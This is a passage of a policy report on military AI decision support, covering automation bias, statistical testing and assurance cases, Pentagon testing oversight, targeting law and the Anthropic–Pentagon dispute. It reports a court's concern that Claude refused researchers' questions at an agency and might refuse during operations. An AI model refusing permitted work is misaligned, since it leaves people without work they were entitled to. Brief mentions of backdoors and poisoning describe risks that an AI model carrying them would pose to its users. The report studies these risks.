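More reliable software can make the remaining errors harder to catch, because people become less watchful when it is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This fits Hawley's complaint about asking Patriot crews to watch a machine that rarely fails.

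An obvious response is to show trainees many failures, such as snow-covered tractors with high scores, missing IFF replies and out-of-date database entries. The West Point result fits the view that training helps, but the researchers did not give failure training to some cadets and withhold it from others. The nine-country study gives some reason to avoid a short introductory course, because people with a little background in AI switched their answers most often. But the study compared different people rather than following anyone through a course, so it doesn't prove that a little teaching does harm.

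Joseph Chapa, the former officer who testified at the September hearing, called for more AI education across the military and special training for targeting staff. Sensible training would include exercises with planted errors, so that instructors could measure how many errors each trainee catches and how many good recommendations they reject. Instructors would need both measures, because trainees taught to distrust everything would catch the errors but also reject good recommendations.

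Designers can also leave some steps to people from the start. Cummings and Guerlain mapped the decisions involved in supervising the Navy's Tactical Tomahawk missile to find which steps software could take over. The map also showed where not to use automation, which they considered equally important. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The average effect across the three was positive, at 0.22, but far from statistically significant.

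### "Accept, accept, accept"

In Katrina Manson's account, an artillery targeter came to click "accept, accept, accept" on Maven's suggestions, which looks like a textbook case of automation bias. Manson told GZERO Media that the process now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding.

But this anecdote doesn't establish automation bias, which means relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Nobody has published how many of the targets he accepted were wrong, or what he would have chosen without the software. If 99 of 100 suggestions were valid, a perfect reviewer would also have accepted those 99, and would differ from a careless one only by rejecting the invalid suggestion.

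Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. A commander could use this to find someone who approves everything within two seconds, but would need cases with known answers to learn whether that person misses errors. The targeter could see little of why the machine had flagged each target, so the experiments make it plausible that he missed some errors, though they can't show that he did.

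### Control of each engagement or command of the mission

If human approval is often a weak check, armies could strengthen it or have people exercise judgement at another point in the process. Critics of fast targeting want a person to exercise real judgement over each engagement. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the September hearing that a compressed process makes it hard to establish whether a person exercised meaningful discernment before a strike.

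The best argument for having a person approve each strike is that decisive facts can appear late. A school bus may stop beside a targeted launcher, or soldiers near it may surrender. A commander who set the limits of the mission that morning couldn't have known, and the software may have no label for either event. A person who looks at the target just before the strike can recognise something nobody planned for. Individual approval also ties a named person to each strike, which makes it easier to ask afterwards what that person knew.

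In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual standard of "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, modelled on mission command, in which a commander sets an operation's purpose, constraints and acceptable level of risk, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. They note that the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons has also moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

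The best argument for having people set limits in advance, rather than approve each action, comes from the way armies already work. A general commands a company without approving every shot it fires. As one soldier comes to direct more robots, over links that the enemy can jam, approval of each action may become impossible or a formality. People could then do more good by reviewing the limits beforehand, such as the area, the hours, the permitted kinds of target and the conditions for stopping. Eight hours of review would allow 72 seconds for each of 400 engagements, or the full eight hours for the limits that govern them all.

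A mistake in those limits can also affect all 400. Mission command depends on subordinates who understand what the commander wants and can tell when an order no longer fits. Hepworth and colleagues accept that trust has to rest on competence at the assigned task, and they rate machines "Yes and No" on several principles of mission command. A lieutenant who finds a field hospital where the map shows an ammunition store will usually know to stop, but a classifier with no label for "field hospital" will assign it another label.

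The experiments partly support both sides. Many people give up a correct answer when a machine disagrees, which supports the complaint that human approval can be nominal. But the experiments don't show that software can substitute for a subordinate's judgement, and the evidence on brittleness suggests that it often can't in unfamiliar conditions.

The choice can vary with the task. When a salvo of missiles is approaching a ship, there is probably no time for human judgement beyond the limits set in advance. When the target is a building on a list that staff have held for years, there is time both to set careful limits and to have a person check current images before approving the strike.

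## What testing can and cannot establish

An officer deciding how closely to check a machine's recommendation needs to know how often the machine is wrong. Testers can estimate that error rate only for conditions like those they tested, and the precision of the estimate depends on how many trials they ran.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose a detection tool gets through n trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the largest p that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time:

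(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Testers therefore need about 300 clean trials to support a limit of 1%, and about 3,000 to support 0.1%. A single failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, so supporting the 1% limit would take about 470 trials.

Live trials are too few to establish very low failure rates. To show that an air-defence system shoots at no more than one friendly aircraft in a million, a rate that could still have produced Patriot's friendly-fire losses in 2003, testers would need three million friendly encounters without a mistake. Simulators can run that many, but the result then depends on how accurately the simulator represents real encounters.

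Trials count in full only if they are independent. If testers take 3,000 images from 30 drone flights, the 100 images from each flight share the same light, the same ground and often the same vehicles. A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent images divides the total by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of images per flight and ρ is the correlation between results from the same flight. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 images provide about as much information as 59 independent ones, so a test with no errors supports an upper limit on the error rate of about 5% instead of 0.1%.

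### When use differs from the test

The bound also assumes that the trials resemble the cases the tool will meet in use. If a share s of real cases are of a kind the test left out, then

actual failure rate = (1 − s) × rate on familiar cases + s × rate on new cases

If a tool fails 1% of the time in tests on familiar cases but 40% of the time on new ones, and 10% of real cases are new, its actual failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%. More tests on familiar cases cannot reveal this higher rate, and even a tool that never failed on them would fail on 4% of all real cases.

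A random sample of real use would expose the problem quickly. Out of 300 cases, about 30 would be new, and the system would fail on about 12 of those. But testers cannot draw that sample before the war starts. Even during the war, a kind of case that never appears in a random sample of 300 could still make up 1% of all cases.

Planners can estimate the share of snowy days from weather records, but an enemy who discovers which cases the tool gets wrong can choose how often they occur. If he makes half of all cases the new kind, the failure rate rises to 20.5%, and if he makes all of them so, it rises to 40%. A commander should therefore look at the tool's failure rate against any trick the enemy can easily repeat, because an average over past cases gives that trick too little weight.

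Testers can respond by measuring each combination of conditions separately, but the number of trials grows fast. Four kinds of weather, three cameras and two height ranges make 24 combinations, and putting an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate for each would take 7,200 trials in total, all without a failure. Twelve well-chosen trials are enough to try every pair of conditions. They may reveal a pair that always causes failure, but they are far too few to measure a failure rate.

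### What an update does to old evidence

Test results apply to one version of a model using particular data sources, so a retrained model needs new tests. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) points out that training twice can produce different models even when the data is the same. A new camera also weakens the earlier evidence, because it changes the input to the model even though the model stays the same.

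Differential testing can save some of that evidence. Testers run the old and new versions on the same images and examine only those on which the two versions disagree. If the versions disagree on 60 out of 3,000 images, a person can check all 60 in a little over an hour at 72 seconds each. This finds new mistakes quickly, but it misses any mistake that both versions make.

Developers who keep reusing the same test images will also get inflated scores. Suppose they test 20 versions of a model on 300 images, and every version has a true accuracy of 90%. If the versions err independently, the best of the 20 will score about 93% by luck. An independent test set that the developers never see prevents them from choosing a version this way.

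Frequent updates leave little time for such testing. In its AI strategy memo, the Pentagon (Department of War, 2026) said it wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. If a tester needs 15 minutes to judge one answer from a language model, 3,000 answers take 750 hours. Five testers would need almost four weeks, nearly the whole 30 days. They could judge 300 answers in two days, but if they found no failures, that would support only the 1% limit on the failure rate.

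### An assurance case for one detection tool

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will perform as required in its intended use. An assurance case is the written argument for that confidence. British military safety standards have long required contractors to supply one showing that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A hypothetical example is a tool that marks enemy howitzers in drone video and sends alerts to an analyst.

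The case for the tool begins with a claim that a test could disprove: under stated conditions, the tool misses at most 5% of the howitzers in view and flags at most 1% of other vehicles as howitzers. A single accuracy figure would be too vague, because it would depend on what share of the vehicles in the test were howitzers.

The stated conditions make up the tool's operating envelope: daylight, farmland without snow, one camera model, a height of 150 to 350 metres, and guns that are not under nets. Larwood and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin around the expected conditions, so the testers also fly at 100 and 400 metres. The researchers caution that validating an envelope is very challenging and still an open research question. One difficulty is that an envelope lists only the conditions somebody thought of. If every test flight took place in spring, nobody knows whether the tool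 works over harvested fields.

The evidence comes from footage that the developers never saw, and the testers count each vehicle only once.

| Test | Cases | Errors | Observed rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered howitzers that the tool missed | 400 | 8 | 2% | 3.6% |
| Other vehicles that it flagged | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 0.85% |
| Howitzers under nets that it missed | 40 | 26 | 65% | 77% |
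| Inflatable dummies that it flagged | 30 | 21 | 70% | 83% |
| False alarms that analysts confirmed | 60 | 15 | 25% | 36% |

The first two results support the claim because both upper limits are below the promised rates. The tool does badly against the red team's nets and dummies. Excluding nets from the envelope keeps the claim true but does not protect the unit, because a drone crew can avoid flying over snow but can't stop the enemy from covering guns with nets. If a third of the guns are under nets, the tool will miss about 23% of all guns. The case therefore needs an instruction that users must not assume the area is clear when the tool raises no alert.

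The last row describes a test of the analysts and the tool together. Twelve serving analysts reviewed alerts at the pace of a real shift. Mixed in with the true alerts were 60 false alarms that the tool had actually produced, which may be harder to spot than wrong labels invented by testers. On a day with 100 uncovered howitzers and 10,000 other vehicles, the tool would raise about 98 true alarms and 50 false ones, and the analysts would confirm 12 or 13 of the false ones. Comparing these analysts with a second group working without the tool would show whether the tool improves the result.

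A more precise tool would make the joint test harder to run. If only one alert in 50 were false, testers would need 3,000 alerts to collect 60 errors, and reviewing them would take 60 hours. Adding errors to the test would save time, but people who expect frequent errors probably watch for them more closely than they would on duty.

Once the tool is in service, runtime monitoring checks whether the argument still holds. Software can compare the drone's height, the light and the camera with the envelope and flag images unlike the training data. It can't determine whether an alert was correct, so analysts also check a random sample of 200 vehicles a day against other evidence. They should find one false alarm a day on average at the tested rate of 0.5%, and four if the rate has risen to 2%. A warning triggered at four false alarms would catch the rise on 57% of days, and would occur needlessly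 on about one day in 50 if the rate were still 0.5%. Missed guns are harder to monitor because someone has to search footage in which the tool found nothing.

The unit also needs a fallback. If an update caused the trouble, it can return to the previous version of the software, but that won't help if the enemy has changed his methods. Then the analysts have to watch the video themselves. A headquarters that has reduced its staff because of the software can't do all the old work by hand, so the fallback has to be a smaller job, such as watching two roads instead of ten. The analysts also have to practise it.

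Finally, the case lists conditions for withdrawing the tool. The unit should write these down before anyone has a reason to dispute them. They might include four false alarms in the daily sample two days in a row, a new camera, a retrained model, or the capture of a drone that carried a copy of the model. The tool then stays off until new tests support the claim.

Some of this work can start before there is anything to test. Larwood and colleagues, who work for a British consultancy, propose that designers draw each exchange between a person and the software, list how it could fail, and trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. In their invented example, software advises air traffic controllers on landing order. One possible failure is that a controller can't understand the advice in time. They trace this to data at the edge of the range the software was built to handle,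 and to a landing order that changes with every small change in input. There is no evidence yet that the method prevents accidents.

### What American rules require

The Pentagon's rules require most of the elements in that case. The Department of Defense manual covers operational testing, which examines whether a system works in realistic missions. It requires an independent test set that includes examples unlike the training data, tests of the model inside the complete system with its users, and tests against attacks such as poisoning. Programmes also need a monitoring plan and criteria that trigger new tests after fielding. Testers must assess whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope. The manual sets no minimum number of trials and lets testers define what counts as an adequate test.

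The manual's largest gap is that it does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, for which it says procedures still have to mature. This excludes the kind of language model that answers questions in Maven, and any planner that learns by trial and error. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that commercial models used in military decision support may not have had enough testing for security and reliability. When they wrote, a Pentagon team had not yet completed the standard assessment framework that the 2026 defence act calls for. They also warn of backdoors. Trials without failures put no limit on that risk unless they happen to include the input that triggers the backdoor.

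The Department of Defense has separate guidance for developmental testing, which engineers do while building a system. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers AI in general, and its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls for repeated evaluation as a system's abilities grow.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office issues test methods and helps develop common tools. Its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability programme has produced open-source software for testing image models. Such tools need upkeep because new attacks appear and the software they depend on changes. Owotogbe and colleagues estimate that the median open-source robustness tool lasts about 3.4 years before its main code goes 180 days without an update. Many weapons stay in service for decades, so an assurance case should record which version of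 a tool produced each result. Later testers can then tell whether an attack was already out of date.

### The testing office after the 2025 cut

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the tests the armed services run on their own weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025). He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons.

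Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, tracked the testing office's authorised civilian posts in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its table adds up to 89 posts before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026, so the testing office has regained some of the posts it lost. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a larger loss of nearly 100 posts, and a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126. The figures may cover different groups of posts.

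The number of weapon programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. The staff cut does not explain all of that fall. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) lists finished tests, cancellations, mergers and the office's own decisions that oversight was no longer necessary among the reasons. The number of programmes per civilian post still rose from about 3.0 before the cut to 3.8 in January 2026.

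Staff told GAO that they now handled more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and feared that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. A halted support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the office lost secure rooms for classified work. These staff have an interest in a larger office, and their fear of hidden faults is their own judgement of the risk. But the loss of specialists matters particularly for machine learning, because a general weapons tester may not notice that 3,000 test images came from only 30 flights.

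Former officials told Defense One that the cut might reduce the quality of the office's second opinions without affecting safety. That is plausible for familiar equipment, because the services have long experience testing it. But the services want their own programmes to succeed, so an outside opinion is most valuable when the evidence is new and hard to interpret.

In an earlier audit, published in December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for improving how the department tests weapons. These included having testers help shape programmes from the start and testing in repeated rounds with regular input from users. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

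### Testing before a war and learning during it

The Department of War's memo lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate where they inhibit rapid fielding. It creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. According to the memo, moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI. It calls for giving operators new tools and getting feedback within days.

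There is a serious argument for limiting testing before a tool is fielded. An army that spends two years testing a detector may end up with one that suits the previous war. American staff improved their models for Ukraine with images of real Russian tanks, which no test range could have supplied in time. Soldiers also die while a useful tool is awaiting approval. Suppose a tool would save two lives a month, and a six-month test might reveal a flaw that would otherwise kill 40 people. The delay would lead to 12 deaths, so the test is worthwhile only if it has more than a 30% chance of finding such a flaw.

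Critics predict the opposite. The Office of Senator Warren (2025) said the cut to the testing office would lead to the deaths of service members. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* reports that former senior defence officials expected faster fielding but worried about losing independent oversight. Neither side has published a count of lives saved or lost.

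Having more testers can also make a test more worthwhile by shortening the delay. If they could finish the same test in one month, the delay would lead to two deaths, and the test would be worth running even with only a 5% chance of finding the flaw. Cutting the testing office may therefore slow deployment if each test then takes longer.

Wartime data also can't show how reliable the software is unless someone finds out whether it was right. The thousands of strikes that Maven assisted in Iran would be a very large test if investigators had established what each target was. They may never learn that a burnt-out lorry was civilian, or that the software missed a launcher. The memo proposes funding tools according to their usage and mission impact, but usage doesn't measure errors. An operator who accepts every suggestion raises the tool's usage figures whether or not the targets are valid.

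Learning in combat works well for mistakes that are frequent, visible and easy to correct, such as a detector often overlooking tanks in snow, but poorly for mistakes that are rare and deadly. Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles were too broad, and this was discovered only after a crew had shot down the Tornado. A test beforehand could have exposed the problem without putting anyone at risk.

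A unit can get some of the benefit of wartime data without that risk by running a new tool in the background. The software processes real footage and stores its alerts, but nobody who approves strikes sees them. Analysts later compare the alerts with what they have learned about the targets. This delays the tool's benefits and doesn't show how people would respond to its advice, so the unit still needs to test the tool and analysts together.

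### Judging plans by fit

*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) argues that past reliability is the wrong standard for plans and predictions. Pfaff, a researcher at the US Army War College, accepts it for classifiers, because someone can check whether a vehicle was a tank and retrain the model if it wasn't. But nobody can know in advance whether a plan will work, and a plan may fail despite being the best one available or succeed despite resting on a false pattern. He adds that a reliable record can cause harm by making people less watchful.

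*Fighting with Data* (2026) proposes assessing how well the people and software together fit the environment in which they are fighting. In its example, a model flags a group of armoured vehicles spaced too widely for defence and too irregularly for attack. Staff suspect a feint, or an attempt to protect something valuable nearby such as air defences, and look for radio signals or supply trucks that would support either explanation. A system with good fit would show them the relevant facts and the limits of its information, help them form plausible explanations, and revise its output as evidence arrived. Staff would score rival explanations by how well each accounts for the evidence, and repeat the assessment in every decision cycle to notice when the system's picture no longer matches reality.

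This is a useful addition for planning tools because it draws attention to changing conditions that an old test score leaves out. It is a weaker basis for approving a tool. The staff who judge whether an explanation is plausible may already have accepted the software's view, so automation bias could raise the scores. Pfaff compares success to that of predators, which only need to catch enough prey to survive. The comparison suits a commander who can try again, but it ignores the harm to people in a building he hits by mistake.

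Pfaff presents fit as a complement to reliability, but the two overlap more than he suggests. For instance, he would score an anomaly detector by its precision and the share of real anomalies it finds, which are ordinary measures of reliability. Testers can also check many parts of a plan, such as whether a bridge can carry a tank or a gun can reach its target. They can even test predictions, if there are enough of them, by measuring their calibration. If a tool gives 100 enemy moves a 70% chance each and only 45 happen, commanders have good reason to trust its next forecast less.

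## Rules, approval and responsibility

A bad test result leads to a tool being withdrawn only if a rule gives someone the duty and the authority to act on it. Governments have written their most detailed rules for weapons, and software that recommends a target to a human may not count as a weapon.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive leaves "appropriate" undefined, so the amount of judgement can vary with the situation. In September 2026, Oliverio still cited the 2023 directive as the Pentagon's requirement.

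Most weapons that select their own targets need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Before fielding, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They look for evidence that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that operators can understand its status and switch it off. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack are exempt, so a new system used like Patriot against missiles could skip the review.

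The directive excludes systems that aren't weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, conclude that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They attribute this omission to the assumption that such software preserves human judgement because it only influences the use of force.

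Under the directive's definition, a semi-autonomous weapon may find targets, point them out to its operator and rank them. A classifier built into a missile launcher therefore has to meet the directive's design and testing requirements, but the same classifier in a headquarters' mapping software does not, even if its output reaches that launcher. The IAPS memo does not interpret the directive as treating Maven and the artillery control system that receives its fire orders as a single weapon system, although one could argue that they form one.

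### British and NATO rules

In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which covers AI throughout British defence, including planning tools, and not only AI in weapons. NATO's members agreed in 2021 on six principles that also apply to AI in general. They are lawfulness, responsibility, traceability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias.

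| Rules | Covers decision support? | Who approves | On what evidence | Who can stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Only as part of a weapon | Senior Pentagon officials, for most autonomous weapons | Realistic tests, including against an adaptive enemy | Operators, through controls the design must include |
| JSP 936 | Yes | Higher officials as the ethical risk rises, up to ministers | A risk assessment, and evidence of performance throughout the system's life | The people responsible for it, through defined means of control |
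| NATO's principles | Yes | Each member state | Tests within clearly defined uses | Users, who must be able to disengage or deactivate the system |

The British approach closes the gap in the American Directive 3000.09, but its effect depends heavily on the risk rating. A team that wants a target recommender quickly could describe it as an aid to analysts and get a low rating, which would keep the decision away from ministers. NATO's principles provide for no approving office and no penalty. They do commit the United States, as a member, to being able to switch off decision support that behaves in unintended ways, which the directive does not require for software outside a weapon.

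### What the law requires before an attack

The law of armed conflict applies to an attack whether or not software was used to plan it. Its basic rule, distinction, allows attacks on fighters and military objects but not on civilians and civilian objects. The fullest statement is in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Britain is a party to the treaty, and the United States has never ratified it but accepts distinction and the duty to take precautions as binding.

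Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. They must also choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm. They must call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. "Feasible" is usually taken to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. By that standard, far more checking is feasible for a building on an old target list than for an incoming missile.

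Software can help planners meet this duty, but it can also extend it. If a program can find every outdated entry in a target list within seconds, a planner who doesn't run it will have trouble arguing that the check was infeasible. It is harder to say whether a government can excuse missed checks as infeasible when its own choices made them so, such as cutting the staff who do them or demanding a thousand strikes on the first day. Article 57 covers people who plan an attack as well as those who approve it, so it arguably applies to whoever set that pace.

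The law sets no percentage for how certain an attacker must be. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to presume that he is, and a similar presumption covers places such as schools. A lawyer can learn little about how much doubt remains from an uncalibrated score of 0.87. An officer who knows that nobody tested the classifier on snow has a reason to seek other evidence. If nobody told her about the gap in testing, she may have acted reasonably on what she knew, and the failure lies with whoever withheld the information.

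### Whether decision support needs a weapons review

Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy. Lawyers disagree about whether a program that recommends targets is a means or method of warfare.

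Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to treat software that recommends targets as a weapon and to make legal review of it mandatory. One argument for this is that a recommender can have more influence on who dies than the missile does. The Tomahawks in Minab apparently hit the building that planners had chosen, and a legal review of the missile would not have found anything wrong with that choice.

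On the narrower view, means of warfare are weapons and the equipment used to fire them. By that definition, a program that gives advice is more like a map or an intelligence report, which nobody submits for a weapons review. A broader definition would also be hard to apply in practice, because Marines also use Maven to file routine situation reports.

It would make sense to choose components for legal review by function, including those that name targets or propose attacks but not those that count fuel trucks. A single yes-or-no review might still achieve little. A recommender that is right 60% of the time isn't unlawful in itself, because officers can verify what it proposes. The useful part of a review would be the conditions that lawyers attach, such as "not for identifying people" or "only with an image less than a month old". Lawyers would also need to specify which changes require a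 new review, because the Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of release.

### When each person relied on another

Suppose an intelligence office lists a building as a barracks and doesn't record that it has become a clinic. A company's software displays the entry without its date. An operator adds the building to a list, and a commander approves the strike. The office, the company, the operator and the commander each have some reason to think that another has checked the entry.

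Several checks can offer little protection if each reviewer relies on the others to catch mistakes. If four reviewers each had a 70% chance of catching a mistake, independently of one another, at least one would catch it more than 99% of the time. If each looked only briefly and had a 10% chance, at least one would catch it about 34% of the time.

The commander is the easiest person to hold accountable. Australian doctrine, quoted by Hepworth and colleagues, says a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and that her job is to make decisions and lead. Software can make some of the decisions, but the commander remains accountable. Accountable commanders are not necessarily guilty of a crime, however. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts accept recklessness, so an honest and reasonable mistake is usually not a crime. Commanders can also be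 guilty if they fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, but only if a subordinate committed a crime, which a program can't do.

The operator has the same defence of honest mistake, though it weakens if he ignored a warning or approved a target without looking at it. A data owner, such as an office that keeps a target database, might never learn which entries led to attacks, and discipline for a missing update is likely to be mild.

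A supplier's liability comes mainly from its contract. American courts also protect military contractors from some claims over design defects, under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that the contractor knew about and the government did not. It is unclear how this would apply to a neural network, whose behaviour is hard to specify precisely. The third condition still gives a company a reason to disclose that its classifier fails in snow. Palantir may be right that data quality was not its job under its contract, but that does not settle whether the company knew that users believed otherwise.

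A clinic can therefore be destroyed without anyone having committed a crime. The state is still responsible for what its armed forces did, and may owe compensation if they broke the law by failing to verify the target.

A signature approving a strike shows who authorised it, which is useful. Officials often cite that approval as proof that responsibility is clear, but it doesn't show that the approver knew how old the data was, had time to question it, or could have refused without damaging her career. It can even make the system less safe if the data owner and the supplier conclude that she will be responsible for any error.

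A more informative record would have people sign for what they know. The data owner would state when the data was last checked, the supplier would state the conditions in which the software had been tested, and the operator would state what evidence he looked at. The commander would still be responsible for the whole decision, but would have a better chance of seeing which part of it was weak.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

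Suppliers can also try to limit use by contract, and in 2026 one such attempt ended in court. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

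Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that frontier models were not reliable enough for weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. He accepted that such weapons may one day be critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research on reliability. He did not object to partially autonomous weapons or to the use of Claude in planning operations. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with what AI can do with data the government is allowed to buy.

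The Pentagon objected largely to a supplier having the final say. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department, although he called the company's concerns understandable. According to DW, a Pentagon spokesman said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, the two limits would have ruled out little that the Pentagon planned. But a government has good reason not to want a company interpreting such terms during a war. If jamming cuts a drone's link to its pilot and the drone finishes its attack alone, it may or may not count as "fully autonomous", and a commander can't wait for a supplier's lawyers to decide.

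Anthropic has the stronger argument on reliability. A use can be lawful in principle and still be something a model does poorly, so permitting "any lawful use" does not settle whether the model works. The supplier often knows the model's failures best, but independent tests could settle the question and would be a better basis for a limit than either party's word.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth used two laws to declare the company a supply chain risk, a designation that bars its products from defence contracts. The two courts that reviewed his decisions reached different results, though they applied different statutes.

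In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had misused the first law. It found that Anthropic's limits for the Pentagon were only written terms, and that the company could neither enforce them technically nor directly see how the military used the model. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the second covers "any person".

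The appeals judges split two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority accepted the Pentagon's concern that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

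The evidence of refusals is weak. In the California record, the agency affected was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version after deployment. The majority relied instead on the company's role in training the model and its ability to offer updates. The general worry is still sensible, because training can make a model refuse without any later action by the company. A refusal is easier to notice than a wrong target, but it could be just as deadly when there is no time to switch to another tool.

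The case was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast.

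The Pentagon has cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and begun removing Claude. The California ruling still blocks the first designation, but the second lets the department exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts. Contractors have to remove them only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic forbids "battlefield management applications", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a partisan site's account of his CNBC interview. Such a ban would cover much of decision support, but it goes well beyond the two limits in the court record. In February, Anthropic approvingly described Claude's use in operational planning.

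### The UN review conference

Diplomats have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

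About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and the convention works by consensus, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Supporters could use the assembly to start talks without consensus, but a treaty reached that way would not bind states that stayed out.

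The published accounts of the outcome do not mention decision support, only weapons that select and attack targets with limited or no human intervention. A program that recommends a target and waits for approval would ordinarily fall outside that description, as it does under Directive 3000.09. A government could argue that 20 seconds per target is "limited" intervention and that the description therefore covers such a program, but the states that opposed binding rules on weapons seem unlikely to accept that reading.

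### The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's proposals

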